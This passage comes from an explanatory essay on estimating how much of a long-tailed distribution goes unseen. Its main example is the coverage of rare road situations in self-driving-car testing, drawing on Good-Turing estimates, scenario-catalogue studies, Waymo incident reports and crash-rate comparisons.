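A builder who wants to use such a formula has to check that the tail is a power law. The common check is to plot frequency against rank on logarithmic axes, where Zipf's law appears as a straight line with slope $-s$. But many other distributions look fairly straight too. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* shows samples of 100 numbers from a power law, an exponential distribution and a log-normal distribution (in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve), and all three look roughly straight.

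The exponent that Newman read off such a line was only slightly wrong, but the error can be much larger. In a similar test in the paper, with 10,000 whole numbers and the same true $\alpha$ of 2.5, the fitted line gave 1.5. Converted to Zipf exponents, the true value is 0.67 and the fitted one is 2, so a very heavy tail would look like a light one. Maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed numbers most probable, gave an $\alpha$ of 2.49.

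To test whether a power law is plausible, the paper recommends measuring the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted law. The analyst then generates perhaps 2,500 artificial data sets from the fitted law, fits each in the same way, and counts how many have a larger gap than the real data. If no more than 10% do, the analyst rejects the power law. With 100 numbers or fewer, the test usually fails to reject the power law even for samples from an exponential or log-normal distribution. A further test compares how probable the data are under a power law and under a rival distribution, and has the advantage that it can be inconclusive.

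These tests work much better with large samples, but they leave out rare situations. Most real data follow a power law only above some minimum value, so the method estimates that minimum and discards everything below it. In a frequency list, the value is the number of times a type has occurred, so the method keeps the common types and discards the rare ones. A successful test would therefore provide no direct evidence about types that occurred once, let alone those that never occurred. According to the paper, two curves can be indistinguishable over the range of the data yet give enormously different predictions beyond it.

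More data cannot fully remove this difficulty. Aliakbarpour, Biswas and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate*, prove that no finite sample can reliably distinguish light tails from heavy ones without some assumption about the shape of the distribution. Their proof hides heavy-tailed pieces in many small, scattered parts of a light-tailed distribution, where a sample is unlikely to reveal them. The paper deals with continuous quantities instead of lists of types. It also offers a test that works if the distribution is smooth and steadily decreasing, but a builder would have to argue separately that the frequencies of road situations or office tasks meet those conditions.

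### When the missing mass is small

An error of 0.8 percentage points hardly matters when the missing mass is 6%, but it matters when the missing mass is 0.01% and a single failure can kill someone. If no type appears exactly once in a system's records, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero. But a type with a probability of one in 20,000 has a 61% chance of being absent from 10,000 records, and a system that handled 100 million cases would encounter it about 5,000 times.

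In such cases the builder needs an estimate that is accurate relative to the missing mass, say within 10% of it. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can achieve this for every distribution, however many records it uses. Their proof starts from a list on which each type is half as common as the one before. It then splits almost every type into a pair, with a quarter of the probability on one member and three quarters on the other, and leaves open which member is more common. Sometimes the records contain one member of a pair but not the other, and nothing from any rarer pair. Those records are equally consistent with having missed the more common member or the less common one, and the missing mass is 7/5 as large in the first case as in the second. Any method must give the same answer for identical records, so its estimate is off by at least a sixth of the true value for one of the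 two distributions. In their proof the chance of such an error is only guaranteed to be at least about 2 in 10,000, but it doesn't fall to zero as the records accumulate.

The distributions on which every method fails have light tails. For power laws, the Good-Turing estimate becomes accurate in relative terms as $n$ grows, because new singletons keep arriving and their number becomes large enough to measure well. A builder facing a heavy tail therefore has more missing mass but can estimate its size better.

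## What do driving records show about rare road situations?

Applying the Good-Turing estimate to driving requires a large set of recorded drives, sorted into situation types, with a count for each type. Published studies supply parts of this. Waymo has measured the small share of its driving that is rare. Other researchers have counted situation types on German motorways and in simulated towns, or calculated how many records a company needs before it can call its list of types complete.

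### How much of driving is rare

Waymo's figure of 0.03% comes from 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. According to *WOD-E2E*, software had already labelled the objects, lanes and movements in the logs. Rules then selected stretches that met written criteria, such as a cyclist losing control nearby, an open car door in a narrow street or a flooded road, and Google's AI model Gemini searched for unusual objects. Together, these steps kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of those miles as long-tail, which leaves roughly 2,070 miles, or one in every 3,100.

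The reviewers saw only what the filter had kept, so the count leaves out strange situations that no rule described. The true share by the reviewers' standard is probably higher than 0.03%. The criteria also include some fairly ordinary driving, such as merging on a freeway or meeting a cable car at a junction, which is not rare in cities that have cable cars.

The figure also depends on how strict the reviewers are. For *nuReasoning*, which draws on the logs of the self-driving company Motional, reviewers confirmed 82% of the clips that Gemini had flagged. If Waymo's reviewers had accepted 82% of the flagged miles, the share would have been 0.09%. Wagner and colleagues put straight driving and regular turns at about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, an older public dataset, so a much looser standard that counted every other manoeuvre as rare would give a share of about 10%.

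By Waymo's count, rare situations make up so few of the miles driven that driving as a whole does not have a heavy tail. They still matter, because ten million miles of driving would include about 3,200 miles of them.

The 0.03% that Waymo reported would be the same whether the rare situations belonged to a few types or many. Suppose that each of the 2,070 miles contained one rare situation. If these situations belonged to 50 equally common types, each type would have turned up about 40 times, and a builder could make a scenario for every type. If they belonged to 100,000 equally common types, the logs would contain only about 2,050 of those types, and 98% of the rare situations that Waymo's cars met next would be of types missing from the logs.

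The 0.03% figure is compatible with Zipf's law at many exponents. With unlimited types, 0.03% of cases fall outside the 37 most common types if $s=3$, the 2,000 or so most common if $s=2$, and the 6.5 million most common if $s=1.5$. The exponent could be calculated from the number of types that the reviewers regarded as ordinary, but nobody has counted those. If ordinary driving consisted of a few thousand types and a single Zipf law described all of driving, $s$ would be about 2, which means a light tail. Real lists seldom follow one law throughout, though, and the rare part could have a much flatter distribution of its own.

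The published dataset breaks down the rare part only roughly, sorting its 4,021 clips into eleven clusters, the largest of which are junctions, debris and pedestrians. The debris cluster covers animals, furniture, broken glass and roadside fires, so it is too coarse for counting types that occurred once. Waymo's researchers compare the "rarity" of their dataset with that of others, but they had Gemini score each clip from 0 to 100 on complexity, risk and long-tail factors. Those scores are judgements about what a scene looks like and don't measure how often it occurs.

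### How many types are there?

The number of types depends on how the analyst describes a situation. Analysts commonly list features, such as the kind of junction, the weather, traffic density and whether a pedestrian is crossing. If $n$ features can each be present or absent, there are $2^n$ possible combinations. Ten features give 1,024 types and thirty give more than a billion.

Some combinations of features are impossible. For example, a car can't change lanes on a road with only one. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) arrange the features in a tree that rules out many such cases. They tested the method on traffic from 100 five-minute simulations in the driving simulator CARLA, with random maps, weather and times of day. They treated every simulated vehicle in turn as the one under test. This gave 1,104 hours of driving, which they cut into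 113,767 segments.

When segment types were based only on the vehicle's behaviour in relation to roads, lanes and signs, every possible type had appeared after 12,233 segments. When they were based on all the features, there were about 5,000 possible types, and 3,702 never appeared. The missing types may account for very few cases or may never occur on any road.

Using a description of intermediate detail, Schallau and colleagues observed 175 types, and the 15 most common accounted for 85,120 segments, or 75% of the total. Zipf's law with $s=1$ fits these frequencies poorly, much as it does for the ESM's help desk. It would give the 15 types only 58% of the segments and make the first type three times as common as the third, but the three most common types each occurred about 11,000 times. The frequencies come from simulated traffic in CARLA, where a program places vehicles at random and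 an autopilot steers them. The vehicles overtook in only 0.25% of the segments on multi-lane roads.

Several groups use highD, a public set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, extracted ten categories of situation from more than 40,000 km of this driving. They found 102,308 cases of following a cruising vehicle, 40,307 of another vehicle overtaking, 2,992 of a vehicle cutting in, and 819 of merging between two vehicles.

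The most common category occurred 125 times as often as the least common. A Zipf law with $s$ of about 2.1 would produce the same ratio between ranks one and ten, but that value is not a reliable estimate of the exponent for driving, because the researchers chose the ten categories and the categories can overlap in time. Even the rarest is a manoeuvre that drivers perform every day, and the list contains no information about anything rarer.

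De Gelder and colleagues use several measures of coverage, including the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one category, which was about 75%. Adding an eleventh category for cars with no vehicle in front would raise this to 100%. They point out that just two categories, motorway driving and all other driving, would also reach 100% but would lose most of the important information.

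They also discuss an earlier metric, which counts the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in the recordings. They object that the count can't be turned into a percentage because nobody knows how many distinct sequences exist. This objection is right if the aim is to cover as many distinct sequences as possible. But the share of cases that belong to unseen sequences can be estimated without that total, using the Good-Turing estimate, which relies on the number of sequences that occurred once.

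### Is the list complete?

A company that collects driving data has to decide when to stop. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat this as a version of the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random picture cards someone has to buy to complete a set.

The company sorts its recorded situations into types and calculates the share of each. It then adds one imaginary type with a small, chosen probability and scales the other shares down so that the total remains 100%. A computer draws types at random according to these shares until every type has appeared, including the imaginary one, counting the draws. The company repeats this many times and finds the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the runs. If it already has more records than that and hasn't found a new type, it concludes that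 no undiscovered type is as common as the imaginary one.

Hauer and colleagues tried this on four lists of road situations. The table gives the number of records needed for 95% confidence:

| List of known types | Imaginary type has probability 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 15 types | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Highway, 45 types | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, 6 types | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
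| City, 30 types | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

Most of these figures match the rule of three, which gives 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000. When the imaginary type is much rarer than the others, anyone who draws long enough to find it has almost certainly found the rest, so the length of the list hardly matters. The two figures near 333,000 are about 11% too high. A type with probability 0.00001 has a 95% chance of appearing within about 299,600 draws, however long the list is, so the excess probably comes from an error in the simulation.

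The 46,007 in the last row has a different cause. Fifteen of the 30 types on that list have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and the simulation runs until all of them have appeared again. The company has already seen those types, and it needs only about 3,000 records to find out whether there is an undiscovered type with probability 0.001, as with the other lists.

In an example for the second list, Hauer and colleagues assume a company has 50,000 records. In their simulation, 46,561 are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that no undiscovered type has a probability as high as 0.0001. For a probability of 0.00001, the company would need 512,982 records, so it would have to keep collecting.

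The first conclusion is too strong because the simulation, like the rule of three, covers only one undiscovered type. If there were 100 undiscovered types, each with probability 0.0001, the chance that at least one would be missing from 46,561 records would be about 60%.

The lists contain almost no information about roads, since Hauer and colleagues invented three of the four. They based the fourth, a city list with six types, on data from the US Department of Transportation, but the people who sorted that data had chosen the six types beforehand, so no seventh could appear. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that their invented frequencies could be far from reality. They also note that the method assumes independent records, and that a company that keeps collecting records in flat country is unlikely to find situations that occur in mountains.

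### The same test on motorway recordings

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) ran this test on real recordings from highD in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They trained a neural network on 9,841 scenes, each showing up to nine vehicles for three seconds. The network assigns each scene to the most similar entry in a catalogue of typical scenes, and each entry serves as a situation type. The researchers set the catalogue's size in advance at 64, 128 or 256 entries. With 256 entries available, the network used 253.

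| Types in the catalogue | Imaginary type has probability 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Increasing the number of types from 64 to 253 raises the number of records needed at 0.001 about ninefold. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that finer sorting requires more data, and note that this contradicts Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of types didn't matter.

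Accounting for the rarest known types removes most of the disagreement. A type that contains only one of the 9,841 scenes has a probability of about 0.0001, and it takes about 29,500 random draws to be 95% sure of meeting it. Meeting both of two such types takes about 36,200. The figures in the first column are close to these numbers, so one nearly empty type in the catalogue of 128 and two in the catalogue of 253 could account for the whole increase. The increase would then have the same cause as the 46,007 in the earlier table. When the imaginary type has a probability of 0.00001, it is rarer than any type in the catalogues, and the gap disappears.

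Roßberg and colleagues balanced the scenes in this study so that about a third show a car keeping its lane, a third a change to the left and a third a change to the right, so the frequencies don't match those of natural driving. When de Gelder and colleagues extracted situations from the same recordings, cars in the middle of a lane change made up about 1.3% of them, although their categories leave out lane changes with no other vehicle nearby. Correcting for the balancing would make lane-keeping types far more common and lane-changing types far rarer, so it would take more records to see every type.

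Roßberg and colleagues also ran only 100,000 simulated collections, although they calculated that the precision they wanted would take trillions. The shortfall is probably less serious than it sounds, because estimating the average to within 1%, as Hauer and colleagues aimed to do, takes no more than about 40,000. But the reported spread is wide, with a standard deviation of 6,179 around the figure of 35,773, and Roßberg and colleagues describe their results as approximations.

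A more basic problem is that the network can't identify a new type of scene, because it assigns every scene to the nearest entry in the catalogue. It would put a car driving the wrong way along the motorway in whichever category looked least different. Detecting unfamiliar situations with such a catalogue would require another rule for rejecting scenes that resemble none of the entries.

Roßberg and colleagues also say they have no reliable measure for choosing how many entries the catalogue should have. With more entries, the typical scenes matched unseen recordings more closely, and the error fell from 4.40 to 2.70. But the network predicted whether a car would change lanes about equally well with all three catalogues, at 86% to 87%. They don't test whether a system that has learned one scene in a category can handle the others, which would be the relevant test for training.

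### Lists that people write and collections that people curate

Many developers want a list of scenarios because testing by distance is impractical. Hauer and colleagues cite a calculation that a car would have to drive 6.61 billion km on German motorways to be likely to meet the circumstances of a fatal accident. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019) converts the required distance into a number of scenarios and finds that it is about ten times the number developers could feasibly simulate. The paper also lists representative catalogues of scenarios among the things still lacking.

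Researchers can build a catalogue of rare situations by designing them by hand. In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed more than 50 types, in which AI models control the people and vehicles around the car under test. In some, a traffic officer gives the car an instruction, and in others the car must decide whether to honk. The researchers placed each type in three to five recorded street scenes, which produced more than 230 scenarios.

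The scenarios are difficult. The best of eight driving programs, trained only on a standard set of recorded driving, scored 0.65 out of 1 on those that test for collisions. But each type has three to five scenarios however often it occurs on the road, so a developer who trained on the collection could not use it to rank the types by probability. The collection's size depends on how many situations the designers thought of and had time to build.

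Collections of real recordings can also misrepresent how often rare situations occur. The *nuReasoning* team started from logs that Motional's engineers had already filtered, then kept a clip only if something unusual had changed the car's behaviour, for instance by making it brake or change lanes. The share of clips showing, say, an emergency vehicle therefore isn't the share of driving that involves one. Wagner and colleagues also chose their thousand scenarios, recorded over two years, for being unusual.

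Roadworks make up a large share of *nuReasoning*, partly because they are frequent in the logs and partly because they vary so much, with different lane closures, temporary signals and altered layouts. To test whether this share was too large, the researchers limited roadworks to 20% of the training clips, and their best model's planning score fell from 73.1 to 68.1 out of 100. This suggests that "roadworks" covers many situation types, each of which a system has to learn. However, the limit also reduced the total amount of training data, and the researchers say they can't separate the two effects. If variety explains the drop, a list that counts roadworks as one type greatly understates the number of scenarios needed to cover them.

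### The exponent for driving

None of these studies gives a Zipf exponent for road situations or estimates the missing mass from the types that occurred once. Several report a frequency for every type they observed, but those frequencies come from a simulator, a handful of broad categories or motorway scenes balanced by manoeuvre, and none of the studies tests them against a power law. Any calculation about driving that uses a power law therefore assumes both the power law and the value of $s$.

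Measuring the exponent would require records of natural driving that nobody had filtered or balanced, with a count for every type of situation, including those that occurred only once or twice. Analysts would have to repeat the count with broader and narrower types to see how much the exponent depends on that choice, and they should treat each whole drive as one sample.

The tail's exponent would probably vary from place to place. Hauer and colleagues point out that cyclists have their own lanes in many European city centres, while traffic in India is mostly mixed, and that drivers must keep right on German motorways but not on American ones. A situation that is rare in one place can be routine in another, so a list of rare situations from one country would be a poor guide to those in another.

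The records needed to estimate missing mass may already exist. Hauer and colleagues write that manufacturers and suppliers working on automated driving usually have databases of real drives, along with the frequencies of situation types for different places and driving tasks. A company could quickly estimate its own missing mass from those counts if it had sorted rare situations into fine enough categories instead of grouping them all under "other".

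## Can a driving system be made safe by fixing each failure as it appears?

A company can put self-driving cars on the road without first listing the situations they will meet, then fix each failure as it appears and keep driving. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this a drive/fail/fix process. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, his summary of a position paper he wrote in 2018, he warns that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety this way.

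### Two systems that fail equally often

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) works through an example with two driving systems. Each meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average and drives a billion miles in testing.

Two hypothetical driving systems each encounter a surprise once every million miles on average, and each is tested for a billion miles. The first has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Testing reveals each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, so testing reveals only about 1% of them. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to about 1.01 million.

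Both systems meet about 1,000 surprises during the test. If the engineers wait until the end to fix anything, about 900 of the first system's surprises will be repeats, compared with about five of the second's. If they fix each kind of surprise the first time it appears, the first system should meet an average of one every 2.7 million miles after only 100 million miles of testing, while the second system's rate will hardly have changed. A company could therefore use its failure log to tell which kind of system it has.

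Both of these systems are extreme cases because every kind of surprise is equally common. The same calculation works when the frequencies of the kinds follow Zipf's law, with each surprise treated as a record. The missing mass is then the share of surprises that remains after the engineers have fixed every kind they have seen.

| Kinds of surprise | Kinds seen in 1 billion miles | Miles between surprises after fixing them | The same after 10 billion miles |
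|---|---|---|---|
| 100, equally common | 100 | over 20 billion | practically unlimited |
| Zipf, $s=1.5$, unlimited kinds | 141 | 11 million | 23 million |
| Zipf, $s=1$, a million kinds | 694 | 1.6 million | 2.1 million |
| 100,000, equally common | 995 | 1.01 million | 1.1 million |

With $s=1.5$, fixing failures as they appear makes the system about ten times safer, and ten times as much driving roughly doubles that gain. With $s=1$, even 10 billion miles leave almost half the surprises in place, and cutting the failure rate by 90% would take 230 billion miles. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, a billion miles would take five years, and 230 billion would take more than a thousand.

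### What a fix repairs

The table depends on the tail, but it also depends on two assumptions about repairs.

One assumption is that each fix repairs only the kind of surprise that prompted it. Suppose instead that the second system's 100,000 kinds fall into groups, and that fixing one kind fixes its whole group. With groups of ten, the distance between surprises after a billion miles is 1.1 million miles. With groups of 100, it is 2.7 million. With groups of 1,000, there are only 100 groups, each turning up about ten times, and the second system behaves like the first. The argument therefore weakens as fixes generalise more widely.

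The other assumption is that every fix works. If each attempt succeeds half the time, the first system still reaches about 150 million miles between surprises, because each kind comes back often enough for several attempts. The second system improves by 0.5% instead of 1%. If half of the kinds can't be fixed at all, the first system never gets beyond 2 million miles between surprises, even though its tail is light. An update can also add new failures to those the engineers still have to fix.

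Koopman's original argument relied only on the heavy tail, and his 2026 restatement adds the problem of fixes that fail. Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, largely because ordinary things combine in so many ways. His example is a stop sign on a pole that somebody is holding. If a pedestrian is holding a pole fixed in the ground, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole up, the car should stay until the worker turns the sign round. A training set may contain many pedestrians, poles and stop signs but no examples that show this difference.

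He then argues that training on a known edge case might not fix it. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one neural network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving decisions, so engineers can't easily work out which new examples would correct a bad behavior. He thinks catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all, and that until then companies will depend on remote staff to help cars that get stuck.

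The definition of an edge case in Koopman's essay makes his claim hard to test. He uses the term for anything under-represented in the training data, and adds that any mistake not caused by an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. Every software failure therefore supports his view, including failures in situations that occur every day.

### School buses

Koopman cites Waymo's trouble with school buses as evidence that retraining can fail. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a bus that is loading or unloading children with its signals on. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to slow or stop for such buses and then drive on.

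Waymo explained the fault in a filing to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that made them get out of the way of buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 introduced a new failure by changing how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as if it were blocking the bus.

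In October, Waymo's engineers identified the fault that led its vehicles to pass school buses illegally, and they updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The filing links twelve citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. But at least four violations came after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, and the Austin school district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

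Waymo and the district also tried to solve the problem with data. They met in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). The district's help with the training didn't solve the problem, according to a March 2026 Wired article that Koopman cites.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether Waymo's recall had fixed the fault. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

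The school bus case has little to do with a heavy tail of situation types. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, so any sensible list of situations would have included them. The case is relevant to the assumption that a fix works, and there it partly supports Koopman. Waymo had a great deal of data and a strong reason to hurry, yet violations continued for months after it declared the fault repaired. If Waymo's statement is right, though, the violations eventually stopped, or at least the citations did.

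The causes of the later violations are also mixed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one that happened on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped. With more training data, the car might not have needed to ask, but the wrong answer came from a person. Nobody has yet published the causes of the other violations, and Waymo's filing doesn't specify whether the November update involved retraining, so the case is weak evidence about end-to-end learning.

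### The power cut and other known situations

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some cars waited too long for an answer.

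CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that officials at a city hearing counted 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections, and that Waymo disclosed it has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for its entire fleet. CBS News also reports that cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, which Waymo doesn't mention as a cause in its post. One car blocked a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to a text message from the mayor to Waymo's chief executive, quoted in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

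If each of the 63 cases was one failed crossing, the cars got more than 99% of the crossings right. Coverage arithmetic would count this as a success because it treats cases as independent and weights them equally. During a power cut, the failures happen together, in the same streets, when the fire brigade most needs them clear. Koopman made this point to the journalist Junko Yoshida, who reports it in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*. If 98% of a thousand robotaxis handle an emergency correctly, twenty are still stuck. They tend to fail in the same way because they all run the same software, whereas human drivers in a blackout make different mistakes from one another.

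A training scenario with one dark traffic light would not have revealed this problem, which involved a city full of dark lights and a small team of remote workers. That situation involves the whole fleet and may not appear in any single car's records until it happens.

More failures followed in 2026. In April a car in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of road although its system had detected that the water might be too deep, and in April and May cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks. Both accounts come from the news aggregator Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), so their details are less certain than those in the federal documents. In July cars ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026). In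 November several cars stalled in San Francisco when heavy rain flooded parts of the city, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

Waymo had already listed some of these situations. Its researchers used flooded roads as one of the criteria for searching the company's logs for *WOD-E2E* about a year earlier, and roadworks are common enough to appear in every collection of difficult scenes. This looks unlike Koopman's second system, in which nearly every failure is of a kind that nobody has met before. The failures could still fit that system if "flooded road", like perhaps "roadworks", covers hundreds of types that need separate training. They could also fit a system with a modest number of types and unreliable fixes. News reports can't settle which is true, because reporters mostly write about failures that readers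 recognise and may never hear about a strange failure on an empty street at night.

### Crash rates

A system can be safer than human drivers without a complete list of situations, which human drivers don't have either. Koopman once slowed down for a dog in the road because it was standing oddly on its hind legs, then found that it was straining at a leash he hadn't been able to see. He writes that safety has always been a matter of catching enough edge cases that the rest are tolerable, not catching all of them.

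The latest figures for Waymo's cars, which come from the company itself, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

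The second percentage corresponds to 55 fewer serious crashes, so the human benchmark must be about 58 and Waymo's count about 3. Waymo's cars had one serious crash per 90 million miles, compared with one per 4.7 million for human drivers. A count of three is small enough that chance could make it misleading. But even if the long-run average over this distance were nine, near the top of the usual 95% range for a count of three, the cars would still have less than a sixth of the human rate.

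Waymo estimates its human benchmark from police reports and the distances people drive in its service areas, and raises the count of injury crashes to allow for the 32% it estimates go unreported. The comparison covers only city streets. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. This objection matters for deciding whether Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a new car, but it matters less to pedestrians, who encounter the full mix of drivers and cars on the road.

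In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, separately compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

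Robotaxi companies have to report bumps that a private driver would never mention to the police. The IIHS therefore read the federal reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, about 22% of the 736 that involved automated vehicles on public roads. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was too small for the difference to mean much. Waymo voluntarily publishes the mileage that the IIHS used. Other companies don't have to publish theirs, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

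These rates count crashes in every type of situation, whether or not anyone has listed it, so they are better evidence about present safety than any estimate of coverage. But they leave out other harms, such as blocking a fire truck, and are poor evidence about disasters that haven't happened yet. An earthquake could stop thousands of cars at once, and an average over 271 million ordinary miles doesn't measure that risk.

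### How many miles a proof takes

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because human drivers cause so few per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Test fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far.

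The smaller figures follow from the rule of three. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 85 million miles, a system that drives 255 million miles without one has a rate no worse than theirs, with 95% confidence. Each fatal crash raises the required distance, to 403 million miles after one and 535 million after two, according to *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019). The paper adds that a change to the system may require more testing. Waymo's 271 million miles are about the distance this test requires when there are no fatal crashes, but Waymo changed the software repeatedly over those miles, and the August 2025 release shows that a new version can be worse than the old one in some way. Clubic notes that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

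### Making rare events happen more often

Simulation can reduce the driving distance needed, but it has to overcome the rarity of safety-critical moments. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng explain in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that almost all driving data contain no information about these moments, so a neural network that learns from such data gets almost no useful signal.

The remedy is to make dangerous moments more common in the simulator and then correct for having done so. Suppose that an encounter $x$ has probability $p(x)$ on real roads and $q(x)$ in the simulator. After $n$ simulated encounters, the estimated crash rate is

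$$\hat f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i)$$

where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the encounter ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. If a car cuts in dangerously in one real encounter out of 100,000, and the simulator makes this happen in one out of ten, each resulting crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The estimate is right on average, and it needs far fewer encounters, because the simulator spends its time where crashes happen.

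The difficulty is choosing which moments to make more common. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated vehicles around the car under test to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They removed the uneventful stretches from the training data, so the learning algorithm saw only the critical ones. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks, with simulated traffic around it, and found the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. If the same gain applied to fatal crashes, 255 million miles would shrink to between 2,550 and 255,000. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) had earlier worked on the same two problems at the AI company DeepMind. Their paper, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, covers finding the situations in which a trained system fails and estimating how likely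 it is to fail.

The correction works only if the simulator can produce every situation in which the car might crash. Where $q(x)$ is zero, the situation never occurs in the simulator, so its crashes are missing from the sum. If engineers build a simulator for Koopman's second system with only the 1,000 kinds of surprise they know about, out of 100,000, it will quickly give a precise estimate of one surprise per 100 million miles. The true rate is one per million, and more simulated driving won't bring the estimate any closer to it.

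Fixing every failure that such a simulator finds has the same limit. Koopman and colleagues compare it to the pesticide paradox in software testing, in which a program that passes all its tests is free only of the bugs that those tests can find. Engineers can partly overcome the limit by having the simulator combine familiar elements in new ways, which would produce some situations nobody had thought of. But to convert simulated crashes into a real crash rate, they still need to know how likely each combination is on real roads, and road records contain hardly any evidence of this for the rarest combinations.

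## How are the tasks of working life distributed?

No published survey appears to record every task people do at work and how often they do it. Such a survey would have to follow people in every occupation long enough to catch tasks they do once a year. The nearest substitutes are a US government list of tasks with frequency ratings, the usage logs of an AI model, and the records that single workplaces keep, such as the ESM's help-desk list.

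### The government's list of tasks

The US Department of Labor sponsors the O*NET database, which describes American occupations and what people in them do. Version 31.0, from August 2026, contains 1,016 occupations and 18,838 task statements, such as modifying software to correct errors. That is about twenty tasks for each of the 923 occupations with detailed data.

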